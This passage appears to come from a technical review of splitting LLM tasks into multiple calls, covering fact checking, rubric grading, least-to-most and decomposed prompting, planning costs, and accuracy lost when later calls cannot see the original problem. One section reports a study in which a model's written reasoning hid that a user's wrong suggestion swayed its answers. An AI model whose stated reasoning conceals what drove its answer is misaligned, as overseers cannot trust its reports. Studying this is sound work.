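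Matching the evidence to the sub-claims gave the best result, but only when the prompt also contained the annotators' verdicts on the sub-claims, which a working system wouldn't have. Without those verdicts, matched evidence did slightly worse than not splitting the claim.

Akhter and colleagues also had the model predict the verdicts on the sub-claims and use those predictions to reach a final verdict. On a smaller test set, F1 was 0.596 with matched evidence and 0.434 with repeated evidence. Wrong verdicts on sub-claims therefore seem to do much less harm when the model can compare each one with the right sentences. A different verifier was 11 points worse at judging the sub-claims but declined to decide more often. With matched evidence, its final score was similar, at 0.584, but this varied widely between runs, so it is only weak evidence that declining to decide is safer.

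On MMM-Fact, a larger collection with six to ten sources per claim, adding sub-claims to the prompt and repeating the evidence for each one lowered F1 from 0.755 to 0.688. Each claim had about two sub-claims, so the evidence in the prompt roughly doubled. Separate calls would avoid that repetition, and the loss may be due more to the long, redundant prompts than to splitting.

### Restoring the context

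Sub-claims can also lose the context needed to understand them. For example, a biographical paragraph about Susan Sarandon may say "She has appeared in several television series." Once a program separates that sentence from the paragraph, the verifier has to guess who "she" is.

In *DnDScore*, Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024) measured how much missing context affects verdicts on sub-claims. They took biographies written by 12 language models and checked every sub-claim against Wikipedia. The verifier marked 36% of the bare sub-claims as supported, compared with 48% when they included the missing context, such as Sarandon's name. About 19% of the individual verdicts changed, mostly from false to true.

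A few verdicts changed the other way, from accepted to rejected. For example, the verifier accepted the statement that "the sitcom" had Matthew Perry as a lead actor, but rejected it when the show's name, *The Matt Payne Show*, replaced "the sitcom". Without the name, the verifier could match the statement to any sitcom starring Perry.

Adding context to a sub-claim brings back some of the problems that splitting was meant to solve, because the longer version contains several facts. In one biography of the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera, the added context gave him another wrestler's real name, so the verifier rejected the true statement that he had begun his wrestling career. Wanner and colleagues instead give the verifier both versions and ask it to judge only the short one. This raised the share of supported sub-claims to 52%, and almost no verdicts changed from true to false.

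These percentages measure how often the verdicts change rather than how accurate they are, because Wanner and colleagues didn't compare the verdicts with human judgements. Repeated facts can also raise a score. When the researchers added context to the original sentences before splitting them, several sub-claims could state the same background fact, such as that Dr. Dre was a rapper. This order gave the highest score, 62%, when the context was also shown alongside, but the score fell to 59% after they removed duplicates.

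### One criterion at a time or the whole rubric

Grading avoids most of these problems. A rubric already lists separate criteria, so nobody has to split a claim, and every call can include the complete text. But several questions about the same text might still interfere with one another, a possibility that the experiments on writing rules left open.

Some developers assume that grading each criterion in a separate call is more accurate. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) present a grading program that does this by default and combines the verdicts with a weighted formula. Their main reason is the halo effect, in which a grader who likes one quality of a text rates its other qualities too highly. They cite earlier research for this.

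A later study, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), tested both versions on the same material. Three inexpensive models graded 1,021 texts from nine datasets, including chemistry answers, learners' essays, dialogues and chatbot replies. Each model made 5,003 judgements one criterion at a time in September 2026, then repeated them eight days later with the whole rubric in one prompt. The study scored both runs against human grades.

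Testing three models on nine sets gave 27 comparisons. In 16, the two versions were equally accurate to within five percentage points, and seven were inconclusive. The other four showed a difference. On the learners' essays, GPT-5.6 Luna was 5.9 points more accurate with the whole rubric than with one criterion at a time, and Gemini 3.8 Flash was 6.1 points more accurate. Grading one criterion at a time made Luna 5.3 points more accurate on answers to questions from an internet forum, and Gemini 4.5 points more accurate on assistants' replies. After a correction for the number of comparisons, only the two gains on essays remained significant in the main test.

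Even there, Luna was not a good grader with the whole rubric. Its accuracy rose from about 14% to 20%, mainly because it had been marking the essays more than a full level too low and became slightly less harsh. Accuracy on syntax rose from 13% to 31%, but accuracy on cohesion fell from 45% to 33%. Seeing all the criteria together may have pulled the grades closer to one another, a kind of halo effect, but the accuracy figures alone aren't enough to confirm this.

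One criterion at a time took 4.9 times as many calls. The cost rose much less:

| Model | One criterion at a time | Whole rubric | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.84 | $1.01 | 1.82 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $20.59 | $11.52 | 1.79 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $4.18 | $3.40 | 1.23 |

Most of the cost came from the text that the models wrote, including their reasoning, and they had to write something about every criterion in both versions. Caching also reduced the cost of using Luna and DeepSeek, by discounting prompts that begin with the same text as an earlier one. Without this discount, grading one criterion at a time with Luna would have cost 2.36 times as much as grading the whole rubric at once. DeepSeek's ratio is harder to interpret, because different companies hosted the model in the two runs and charged different prices. At DeepSeek's own list prices, the ratio would have been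 1.56.

Separate calls also meant that fewer judgements were lost when a call failed. Nine of DeepSeek's single-criterion calls failed and nine judgements were lost, while five failed whole-rubric calls lost 24.

The companies could have updated their models during the eight days between the runs. The models are also not perfectly consistent, and two runs of Luna agreed on only 71 of 82 judgements in a spot check. The rubrics were short, averaging between two and ten criteria per text. In Eliav's writing tests, the sharpest declines came between 20 and 40 rules, so separate calls might have a clearer advantage with rubrics of that length.

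## Splitting a chain of reasoning into steps

The steps of a word problem usually depend on one another, unlike the criteria of a rubric, which a model can judge in any order. Two methods from 2022, least-to-most prompting and Decomposed Prompting, therefore pass the result of each step to later calls.

### One word problem, two methods

Suppose Elsa has 5 apples and Anna has 2 more than Elsa. How many do they have together? Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, introduced least-to-most prompting, which would take three calls here:

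| Call | What the prompt contains | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Examples of listing sub-questions, the whole problem | How many apples does Anna have? |
| 2 | Examples of solving, the whole problem, the sub-question | 2 + 5 = 7 |
| 3 | Everything in call 2, its answer, the original question | 5 + 7 = 12 |

For a word problem, no information is lost between these calls, but the prompts get longer with each step.

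Khot, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposed Prompting*, divide the work between a decomposer and several handlers. The decomposer is a prompt with examples of planning. A handler is a prompt with examples of one small task, or an ordinary program such as a search engine. The decomposer writes one sub-question at a time and names the handler that should answer it. A controlling program delivers the question and adds the answer to the decomposer's prompt. The apple problem could run like this:

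| Call | What the prompt contains | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1, decomposer | Examples of planning, the whole problem | Ask the addition handler for 5 + 2 |
| 2, handler | Examples of addition, "5 + 2" | 7 |
| 3, decomposer | Everything in call 1, the first sub-question and its answer | Ask the addition handler for 5 + 7 |
| 4, handler | Examples of addition, "5 + 7" | 12 |
| 5, decomposer | Everything in call 3, the second sub-question and its answer | A marker that the work is finished |

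A handler receives only its sub-question, so it can fail if the sub-question leaves out a fact it needs. For example, a handler couldn't answer "How many apples does Anna have if she has 2 more than Elsa?" because the question omits that Elsa has 5. But the handlers' prompts stay short however long the problem is, and a developer can test or replace one handler without changing the others.

### Problems longer than the examples

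Zhou and colleagues' largest gain was on SCAN, a test in which the model translates commands such as "look thrice after jump" into sequences of actions such as JUMP LOOK LOOK LOOK. In the length version of the test, the commands require longer sequences than any in the training data. Code-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, got 16.2% of these commands right with chain-of-thought prompting and 99.7% with least-to-most prompting. It got 16.7% with few-shot prompting that included no reasoning, so writing out the reasoning didn't help by itself.

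The chain-of-thought and least-to-most prompts used the same 14 examples of translating commands. Least-to-most also had eight examples of breaking up a long command, one of which splits "look around right thrice" into "look right", "look around right" and "look around right thrice". In each solving call, the model then translates a command that adds a little to one it has already translated, so even the longest command becomes a series of steps about as hard as the examples. With chain-of-thought, the model had to work out for itself how to extend the examples to longer commands.

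The effect of length is more gradual on a simpler task. The model receives a list of words and joins their last letters, so "thinking, machine" becomes "ge". The examples had two or three words, and the tests had up to 12.

| Words in the list | Chain-of-thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84.2% | 94.0% |
| 6 | 69.2% | 88.4% |
| 8 | 50.2% | 83.0% |
| 10 | 39.8% | 76.4% |
| 12 | 31.8% | 74.0% |

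As the input grows from 4 words to 12, each additional word reduces the number of correct answers by about 11% on average with chain-of-thought, and by about 3% with least-to-most. Least-to-most prompts contained more text, so Zhou and colleagues also tried chain-of-thought with eight examples instead of two. This raised its accuracy on 12 words only to 38.4%.

Most of the remaining errors with least-to-most prompting came from joining the letters. In one case, the model had to add "w" to "dte" and returned "dte" unchanged. The model rarely made mistakes when picking out the last letter of a word.

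### School mathematics

The gains were much smaller on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Zhou and colleagues gave the model one solved example, a two-step problem about apples.

| Steps in the test problem | Chain-of-thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.7% | 74.5% |
| 3 | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| 4 | 59.4% | 59.7% |
| 5 or more | 39.1% | 45.2% |
| All problems | 60.9% | 62.4% |

Least-to-most was ahead by six points on the longest problems and slightly behind on those no longer than the example. The pattern is the same as on SCAN, but it isn't evidence for separate calls, because Zhou and colleagues kept the prompt simple by having the model list the sub-questions and answer them in a single response. A second request only collected the final answer. The comparison therefore measures the effect of listing sub-questions first.

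Another version used separate prompts for listing the steps and solving them, with four solved problems from GSM8K as examples. It got 68.0% of the test problems right, compared with 68.6% for chain-of-thought with the same examples. Most test problems no longer needed more steps than these examples did.

In an earlier draft, this chain-of-thought prompt scored 62.8%. One of its four examples stopped a step early, giving the cost of some drinks ($17) as the answer instead of the change from a $20 bill ($3). That mistake lowered accuracy by about as much as least-to-most had raised it on the longest problems, so small differences between prompting methods may just reflect how carefully someone wrote the examples.

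The gain is also small because finding the right sub-questions is often the hard part of a mathematics problem. Zhou and colleagues report that once a person wrote the sub-questions, the model could solve almost every problem it had failed. On SCAN and the letter task, a simple rule produces the sub-problems. Least-to-most also raised accuracy on DROP, a set of reading-comprehension questions with many numerical answers, from 59.6% to 73.4% for passages about football and from 74.8% to 82.5% for the others. Zhou and colleagues think this is because most DROP questions are trivial to break up.

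### The same steps in one prompt or several

When least-to-most beats chain-of-thought on SCAN, the cause could be the particular steps or the separate calls. Khot and colleagues held the steps constant in a test where the model had to join the third letters of several names. GPT-3 couldn't reliably pick out a letter by its position, so one handler listed each name's letters with their positions and another selected the right one. For comparison, a chain-of-thought prompt had the model write out the same procedure in one response.

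The separate prompts got close to 100% of the answers right on lists of up to five names. The single prompt did worse, and its accuracy fell as the lists grew. Both versions produced the same kind of error, such as returning "c" as the third letter of "Nancy", but the single prompt did so more often.

This is better evidence for separate prompts than the SCAN results, but the two versions still had different examples. Each handler had examples of its own small task, while the examples in the single prompt had to cover every step of the whole task. Length limits at the time made this difference larger. In a test with invented facts about films and awards, the prompt could hold only 2,049 tokens, so Khot and colleagues had to shrink the test to fit at least four chain-of-thought examples, while each handler had eight. Newer models accept hundreds of times as much text, so a developer can now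 put far more examples in a single prompt.

Khot and colleagues also tested reversing lists of words. The decomposer cut a list in half repeatedly until each piece was short enough to reverse in one call, then joined the reversed pieces. This worked on longer lists than chain-of-thought could handle. However, they ran the test on an older version of GPT-3 because the newer one could already do the task.

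Khot and colleagues raised accuracy on GSM8K from 36% to 50.6% by adding a call that read the model's chain-of-thought response and extracted the final number. In the baseline, a program searched each response for the words "answer is" and failed when the model had phrased its conclusion differently. The reasoning still took place in one call, so the gain didn't come from splitting it.

Splitting has a clearer purpose when one step has to search for information. One test question asks which country the manufacturer of the roller coaster Lost Gravity comes from. A search for the whole question can find the page about the ride, but the system also needs the page about the manufacturer, Mack Rides, whose name isn't in the question. If the system first asks who the manufacturer is, it can use the answer in a second search. On three collections of such questions, searching once per sub-question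 beat a single search in every setting except one, where the results were comparable. An ordinary chain-of-thought response can't include these searches, because the model doesn't receive any new text while writing it.

### Whether the final answer depends on the written steps

Another reason to split a chain of reasoning, besides accuracy, is to let a person check how the model reached its answer. This works only if the written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects the process that actually produced the answer. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues) tested whether splitting makes reasoning more faithful, using a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3, from 2023.

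One example question is whether the cartoon dog Scooby Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch. With chain-of-thought, the model reasons freely and then answers. In a second method, the model writes sub-questions (what kind of animal Scooby Doo is, how big a Great Dane is, and how big a pouch is) and answers them in the same response. A third method, factored decomposition, puts each sub-question in its own call, without the original question. A final call then receives the original question with all the sub-questions and their answers.

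Each method had examples based on the same 14 questions. The tests covered 300 multiple-choice questions from each of four collections.

| Questions | Few-shot, no reasoning | Chain-of-thought | Sub-questions in one response | Sub-questions in separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (yes or no) | 77.0% | 87.3% | 86.7% | 83.0% |
| StrategyQA | 79.0% | 87.0% | 88.0% | 83.0% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 88.0% | 91.0% | 90.3% | 85.7% |
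| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 74.7% | 78.7% | 77.3% | 75.3% |
| Average | 79.7% | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |

Having the model write sub-questions instead of reasoning freely lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, or about five of the 1,200 questions, which could easily be chance. Moving the sub-questions to separate calls lowered it by another 3.8 points, or about 46 questions. The model sometimes wrote a sub-question that made no sense without the original question, got no useful answer, and then repeated it without fixing it.

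Radhakrishnan and colleagues first tested faithfulness by cutting the reasoning short. They asked the model for its final answer with none of its reasoning, then with only the first step, and so on. If the model gives the same answer with little or none of its reasoning, the reasoning probably had little effect on the answer. Their score, which rises with the share of answers that change, was 10.8 for chain-of-thought, 11.7 for sub-questions in one response, and 20.5 for separate calls.

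In the next test, they had the model insert a mistake into one step, rewrite the steps after it, and answer the question. The final answer changed in 9.6% of cases with chain-of-thought, 28.7% with sub-questions in one response, and 33.6% with separate calls. This result is harder to interpret because, with chain-of-thought, the model may have corrected the mistake in the steps it rewrote. Its answer would then stay the same even though it depended on the reasoning. The test that cut the reasoning short avoids this problem because the model doesn't write any new steps. That test also favours separate calls, but it shows almost no benefit from sub-questions in one response.

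In another test, the person asking the question said they thought a certain answer was correct, and that answer was always wrong. The model never mentioned this suggestion in the reasoning that the researchers examined, so a reader of the steps wouldn't see what caused any drop in accuracy.

| Method | Accuracy without the suggestion | Accuracy with the suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 86.0% | 64.7% |
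| Sub-questions in one response | 85.6% | 56.5% |
| Sub-questions in separate calls | 81.8% | 72.6% |

With the suggestion, separate calls become the most accurate of the three methods. A call that asks only how big a kangaroo's pouch is doesn't contain the person's opinion, so the opinion can't affect its answer. The calls that write the sub-questions and choose the final answer still contain it, which may explain the remaining loss of nine points. In a different test of bias, the correct choice was "A" in every solved example, but this made little difference to any of the three methods.

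The more a model relies on its written steps, the more often a wrong sub-answer will make its final answer wrong. Someone who reviews each step might accept this risk in exchange for reasoning they can check, but it's a poor trade for a developer who only uses the final answer, unless misleading text in the prompt is a serious concern.

### What planning adds and what it costs

*Select-Then-Decompose* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of organising the steps on a newer model, GPT-4o-mini, and counted the tokens each one used. Direct prompting and chain-of-thought each took one call. ReAct alternated between thinking about what to do next and doing it. The linear method wrote a complete plan, then carried out the steps in order, one call each. The graph method also began with a plan, but its plan specified which sub-tasks depended on which, so that independent ones could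 run in parallel. Every call that carried out a planned step included the original question, so any losses aren't due to leaving it out.

In the table, each score is an average over five runs, with the average number of tokens per problem in brackets.

| Task | Direct | Chain-of-thought | ReAct | Linear plan | Graph of sub-tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 32.8 (106) | 93.5 (396) | 91.6 (2,700) | 92.5 (2,443) | 90.8 (1,943) |
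| MATH (competition problems) | 17.1 (240) | 50.1 (890) | 44.7 (5,866) | 52.1 (10,521) | 48.0 (4,330) |
| HumanEval (programming) | 83.6 (328) | 86.2 (725) | 89.9 (3,422) | 82.5 (7,887) | 84.3 (3,857) |
| Story with 5 trivia answers | 46.5 (497) | 49.6 (591) | 61.5 (3,552) | 62.5 (8,630) | 64.3 (3,432) |
| Story with 10 trivia answers | 51.4 (721) | 51.3 (816) | 62.7 (4,966) | 54.3 (18,784) | 63.9 (6,596) |
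| HotpotQA | 60.3 (1,349) | 63.2 (1,467) | 53.3 (5,181) | 63.0 (8,255) | 65.2 (6,600) |

On GSM8K, chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning, raised accuracy by 61 points over a direct answer. Every method that used more calls did slightly worse than chain-of-thought. The graph method scored 58 points above direct answers, and a researcher who made only that comparison would have wrongly credited the gain to splitting.

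Splitting helped most clearly on the trivia stories. The model had to write a story on a given topic that included the answers to 5 or 10 trivia questions, and the score was the share of correct answers in the story. The questions are unrelated, so this task is closer to the independent sub-tasks of fact checking than to a chain of reasoning. The graph method beat chain-of-thought by about 15 points with 5 questions and 13 with 10. On HotpotQA, where one fact leads to the next, it was ahead by only two points.

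Liu and colleagues say the graph method uses about four times as many tokens as the single-call methods, and the linear plan about ten times as many for the stories with five answers. The single-call methods include a wordier one that writes a plan before solving. Compared with chain-of-thought alone, the graph method used 4.5 to 8 times as many tokens, and the linear plan 5.6 to 23 times as many. The linear plan averaged five to eight calls, compared with about four for the graph method, and each of its prompts repeated the question and the results so far.

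The linear plan's two-point lead on MATH therefore took almost 12 times as many tokens. The lead is also small, at about 12 of the 617 test problems. That many tokens would be enough for self-consistency, the repeated attempts and vote described earlier, but Liu and colleagues didn't include it as a baseline.

To avoid generating a plan for every problem, they built a system that uses a first call to choose a method for each one. After the system applies the method, another call rates its confidence in the answer from 0 to 1. If the rating is below 0.7, the system tries a different method, for up to three attempts. About 85% of final answers came from single-call methods. On HotpotQA, the system scored 65.3, almost the same as the graph method, while reportedly using 1,640 tokens instead of 6,600.

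The real saving is probably smaller. Choosing a method, applying it and checking the answer takes at least three calls, but the paper reports an average of 1.14 calls per question on HotpotQA. The counts seem to leave out the calls for choosing and checking, which both include the full question and its accompanying text. On the stories with ten trivia answers, where splitting helped most, the system scored 55.7, eight points below the graph method.

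### Splitting again until the pieces are easy

A plan with one level of sub-tasks can still leave some that are too hard. *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2025) lets the model keep splitting until it judges each piece simple enough to solve directly. The divide-and-conquer method that Zhang and colleagues used for multiplication does this too, but only with independent pieces, whereas the 2025 method lets one sub-problem use the answer to another. For example, to replace each word in a list with its length and then reverse the list, the model labels the replacement step and uses that label in the reversal step. A program solves the replacement step and puts its answer in place of the label.

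The call that solves a piece doesn't receive the original problem or the other pieces. The call that merges the answers receives the problem that the model split, so it can sometimes repair a mistake. In one run, the model left the list of words out of the first sub-problem. The solving call returned a request for the words, and the next call had nothing to reverse. The merging call identified the error and solved the whole problem.

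Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues tested the recursive method with Llama 3 70B on 100 problems at each length. They compared it with chain-of-thought and least-to-most prompting. For each of these baselines, the model worked through the problem in a single response, repeated this several times, and chose the most consistent answer. The baselines always used at least as much computation as the recursive method when each output token is counted as three input tokens.

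In every test, the baselines did as well or better on short lists and the recursive method did better on long ones. On the task of joining a letter from each word, the recursive method overtook least-to-most between 20 and 50 words when the prompts contained examples of that task. It overtook chain-of-thought between 10 and 20 words when the examples came from unrelated tasks. On the task of replacing words with their lengths and reversing the list, the crossover came between 5 and 7 words.

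The recursive method could be ahead and still be unreliable:

| Words in the list | Accuracy with examples of the task | Accuracy with unrelated examples |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98% | 93% |
| 10 | 91% | 85% |
| 20 | 85% | 71% |
| 50 | 80% | 42% |
| 70 | 84% | 28% |
| 90 | 45% | 11% |

A short formula explains why there is a crossover. If the merging call doesn't repair any mistakes, then

accuracy with splitting = P(good split) × P(correct merge) × P(all pieces correct)

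For lists of ten words with unrelated examples, the method made four calls per problem, which fits one call to split the problem, two to solve the halves and one to merge the answers. The splits were always right, each half was solved correctly 93% of the time, and the merges were right 99% of the time. The formula gives 0.93 × 0.93 × 0.99, or 86%, close to the 85% in the table. A model that answers the whole problem correctly 90% of the time would do better without the split.

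No probability can exceed 1, so splitting can only help if

P(good split) × P(correct merge) > P(correct without splitting)

Splitting a problem helps only when each piece is easier than the whole, and when splitting and merging together are easier than solving the problem directly. The model already gets short lists right nearly every time, so the extra steps mostly add chances to fail. On long lists, its direct answers are wrong often enough for splitting to help, as long as merging stays reliable. With unrelated examples, the merges were right 96% of the time for lists of 20 words but only 81% for lists of 90.

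These tasks are unusually well suited to splitting, because any list can be cut in half and the results only have to be joined. A short program could do them perfectly. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues acknowledge that many problems, especially in the natural sciences, are harder to divide.

### Models that already reason in steps

Reasoning models complicate all of these comparisons because they can split a problem into sub-questions within one response. Much of the advantage of least-to-most prompting came from showing an older model how to handle problems longer than the examples in its prompt. A model that has learned to work through long problems on its own needs less of that help.

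Liu and colleagues tried reasoning models in both roles of the graph method, writing plans and carrying them out, on MATH problems. They compared Qwen2.5 models of three sizes with versions trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. When the same ordinary model wrote all the plans, the reasoning models carried them out better than the ordinary ones at every size.

Reasoning helped less consistently with planning. The ordinary models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters often wrote plans that didn't follow the required format, and the reasoning versions made this mistake less often. At 14 billion parameters, the reasoning version wrote more invalid plans than the ordinary one. In a separate test with ordinary models, using a larger model to carry out the plan improved accuracy much more than using a larger model to write it. A developer who splits a problem can therefore save money by using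 a cheaper model to write the plan, as long as it follows the format.

This experiment compares reasoning models with ordinary ones using the same split, so it doesn't show whether a reasoning model does better with the split than without it. The closest comparison is Radhakrishnan and colleagues' test, in which an older model broke each question into sub-questions and answered them in one response, with everything still in its context. The model was about as accurate as with chain-of-thought, but less accurate when it answered the sub-questions in separate calls.

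The condition for recursive splitting also suggests that better reasoning narrows the range of problems worth splitting. Suppose a model splits a problem and merges the answers correctly 96% of the time. If better reasoning raises its direct accuracy from 80% to 97%, splitting can no longer help, even if the model solves every piece correctly. Better reasoning may also make splitting and merging more reliable, but even if they never failed, splitting could add at most three percentage points. Splitting has more room to help on longer problems, where direct accuracy is still low.

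## What a step loses when it cannot see the original problem

A chain of calls can fail even if the model splits the problem well and follows every prompt, because one call may leave out something that a later call needs. Radhakrishnan and colleagues measured a drop in accuracy with separate calls, but they also changed the number of calls, so their result doesn't isolate this effect. Bu and colleagues kept the calls the same and varied only what the later ones received.

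### How a correct list leads to a wrong answer

In one GSM8K problem, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which increase the value of the house by 150%, and the task is to find his profit. The 150% applies to the house's original $80,000 value, so the value rises by $120,000 to $200,000. Josh has spent $130,000, so his profit is $70,000.

Suppose a developer splits this into three calls. The responses below are invented.

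| Call | If later calls receive only the previous message | If later calls also receive the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the quantities and the question | Price $80,000; repairs $50,000; increase 150%. Find the profit. | The same |
| 2. Write the arithmetic | 2.5 × (80,000 + 50,000) − 130,000 | 2.5 × 80,000 − 130,000 |
| 3. Calculate | 195,000 | 70,000 |

Every number in the list is right, but the list omits what the 150% is a percentage of, so the model has to guess in the second call. The third call receives only an expression. The model evaluates it correctly, and nothing in that call could reveal the mistake.

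### The same calls with and without the problem

Bu and colleagues tested a similar main pipeline (a fixed series of calls), but with four calls. The first lists the numerical quantities and the question, and the last gives the answer in a fixed format. In one version, each later call receives only the previous call's message, while in the other it also receives the original problem. Both versions use the same model, prompts and limit on response length. They call the difference in accuracy between the two versions the decomposition tax.

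Because the prompts are identical, the later ones tell the model it doesn't have the original problem even when it does. This contradiction may have made re-grounding slightly less effective.

The experiments covered 21 downloadable (open-weight) models with 1 to 24 billion parameters. Each test used 200 problems from either GSM-Hard, a harder rewrite of GSM8K, or MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The table shows MATH-500 accuracy for the model that lost the most accuracy and for the three newest models.

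| Model | Four calls, without the problem | Four calls, with the problem | Single call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.0% | 55.5% | 79.5% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 45.0% | 82.0% | 86.5% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 55.5% | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 55.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |

Gemma 3 lost 40.5 points without access to the original problem. Its successor, Gemma 4, can solve most of these problems in one call but still lost 37.0 points. Of the 20 models that ran this pipeline under the same length limit, 17 had a loss clearly above zero on MATH-500 and 16 on GSM-Hard.

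Restoring the original problem to every call, or re-grounding, usually didn't make the split worthwhile. The re-grounded four-call pipeline still averaged 12 points below a single call and beat it in only 17 of 104 comparisons. The true gap may be larger, because some single-call responses hit the length limit before reaching an answer. Where a single call beat the pipeline without the original problem by more than five points, re-grounding recovered a median of 63% of the difference. The rest of the gap must have another cause, such as mistakes in the additional steps.

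### Checking that the missing problem causes the loss

Adding the problem to each call also makes the prompts longer, and the model might do better just because it processes more text. To test this, Bu and colleagues replaced the problem with a placebo that kept its layout and at most one of its words, with a blank for each of the others. The placebo added at least 60% as many tokens as the real problem. On GSM-Hard, it lowered the accuracy of the three models they tried by 1.0, 0.5 and 1.0 points. They didn't run it on MATH-500.

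They also tried showing only part of the problem. They had predicted that showing half would recover at least 30% of the loss, but it recovered almost nothing for any of the three models. Showing three quarters recovered between 15% and 40%.

A short calculation suggests why. Suppose the model needs four facts to solve a problem, and each independently has a 50% chance of being in the half it can see. It will see all four only about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). With three quarters of the problem visible, the chance rises to about 32% (0.75⁴). Real problems vary more than this, but a developer who trims the original to save tokens could easily lose most of the benefit of including it.

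Other checks ruled out simpler explanations. Qwen2.5 7B's loss on MATH-500 was similar whether it always chose the likeliest next token (38.0 points) or chose with some randomness (an average of 39.2 points over 20 runs). Unreadable answers can't explain the losses on MATH-500 either, because even in the worst case the scoring program failed to read only 9 of 200 answers.

### Why a list loses more than a restatement

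Most of the loss depended on what one call was told to pass to the next. Bu and colleagues call an interface condensing if the sending call is told to pass on only "the numerical quantities given and exactly what is asked", and preserving if it is also told to include "every relationship stated between them". Across their main tests, the average loss was 15.2 points with condensing interfaces and 3.9 with preserving ones.

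The condensing messages in those tests were lists and the preserving ones were prose, so the format could also have made a difference. To separate the two, they tried all four combinations in a three-call pipeline. These are the losses for Gemma 3 12B on MATH-500, in percentage points:

| What the call must pass on | As prose | As a list |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities and question | 11.5 | 36.5 |
| Quantities, question and relationships | 4.5 | 7.0 |

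With a list, asking for the relationships cut the loss from 36.5 points to 7.0. Switching to prose without asking for them cut the loss to 11.5 points, perhaps because it is hard to write a sentence about two numbers without mentioning how they are related. In the house problem, the longer instruction should make the first call record that the 150% applies to the value before the repairs.

The instruction to keep relationships also reduced the loss from using a list for all nine models tested on MATH-500, including the three newest, and for three of the four tested on GSM-Hard. The effect of format was less consistent. On MATH-500, content and format had similar effects when averaged over the nine models, but on GSM-Hard, format made little difference for three of the four models.

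The phrase "numerical quantities" may encourage a model to write down little besides numbers. When Bu and colleagues removed the mathematical vocabulary from the three-call prompts, the accuracy loss from condensing the problem into a list shrank by 11.5 to 35.0 points in the seven models that had shown a loss. But four of five models still lost accuracy after the same change to a four-call pipeline, so careful wording doesn't reliably prevent the loss.

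The loss was also larger for 10 of 11 models on each benchmark when the next call had to return only an arithmetic expression than when it could reason first.

### Which call should receive the problem again

Including the original problem again in every call means paying to process it each time, which is expensive if the original is long, such as a stack of interviews. A developer who can afford to include it again in only one call might choose the earliest possible one, since every later call depends on that call's output. Bu and colleagues tested this with a pipeline in which the first call restates the problem fully, the second condenses it into a list and the third solves it from the list.

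Giving the original problem to the third call recovered 23.5 points for Gemma 3 12B on MATH-500, almost as much as the 25.0 from giving it to every later call. Giving it to the second call lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. The second call already has a full restatement, and its instructions still tell it to pass on only the quantities and the question, so the third call lacks the relationships it needs unless it is given the original problem.

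Re-grounding only the third call worked better than re-grounding only the second for all seven models on both benchmarks. Re-grounding only the second call was worse than no re-grounding for all seven models on MATH-500, by 0.5 to 7.0 points, and for three of the seven on GSM-Hard.

For the same reason, if one call lists the events in the interviews and the next decides which caused which, the second call should receive the interviews along with the list. If sending them again costs too much, the first call should at least record every causal statement the speakers make.

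### Predictions that failed

Bu and colleagues also proposed a rule for predicting which call would benefit from re-grounding. Under this rule, a condensed message hurts a call that must output only an expression, but not one that can reason its way to an answer. They settled on their predictions before running two new pipelines.

One pipeline sent the same kind of condensed list to an expression-only call and a reasoning call. The results contradicted the rule for all four models. Showing the original problem again recovered 1 to 9 points for the expression-only call and 3.5 to 46 for the reasoning call. In the second pipeline, every interface should have passed on enough information, so the rule predicted no loss, but three of the four models lost 6 to 10.5 points.

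A pipeline may lose accuracy mainly when the call that does most of the problem-solving can't see the original problem. In the first pipeline, that call was also the one free to reason, so the experiment can't show which trait explains the loss. For now, a developer has to find the vulnerable call by giving the original problem back to one call at a time and measuring the difference.

The causes of the loss also changed between generations of models, which Bu and colleagues hadn't predicted. On MATH-500, older models usually lost the most accuracy because the sending call left out information. For Gemma 4 12B, switching between a condensing list and a preserving restatement changed the loss by only about 1 point, while restricting what the next call could write changed it by about 14.

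The researchers originally registered the study to test a program that reads a pipeline's prompts and chooses which calls to re-ground. They withdrew those predictions without formally scoring them, and wrote down the full grouping of their statistical tests only after the experiments ended. This makes the count of significant results less convincing, but losses of 37 and 40.5 points on 200 problems are far too large to result from how the tests were grouped.

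The size of the loss may differ for other tasks and models. The main tests were all mathematical, and the largest model had 24 billion parameters, which is small compared with the best commercial models. On the task of joining the last letters of words, two models lost less than on MATH-500 in all four comparisons. With one pipeline, for example, Qwen2.5 7B lost 7.5 points on the letter task and 27.0 on MATH-500.

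The version without the problem gives each call less context than methods such as least-to-most prompting do, because each call receives only the latest message. Bu and colleagues didn't test a pipeline that drops the problem but keeps all the earlier messages, which might lose much less. They also didn't give the version without the problem extra computation to match the re-grounded one, which used a median of 17% more tokens.

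### A request revealed over several messages

People often split a request without planning to, by sending part of it to a chatbot, reading the response and then adding details. The model still has access to the whole conversation so far each time it responds. But it has to write its early responses before it has all the information, and those responses stay in the conversation.

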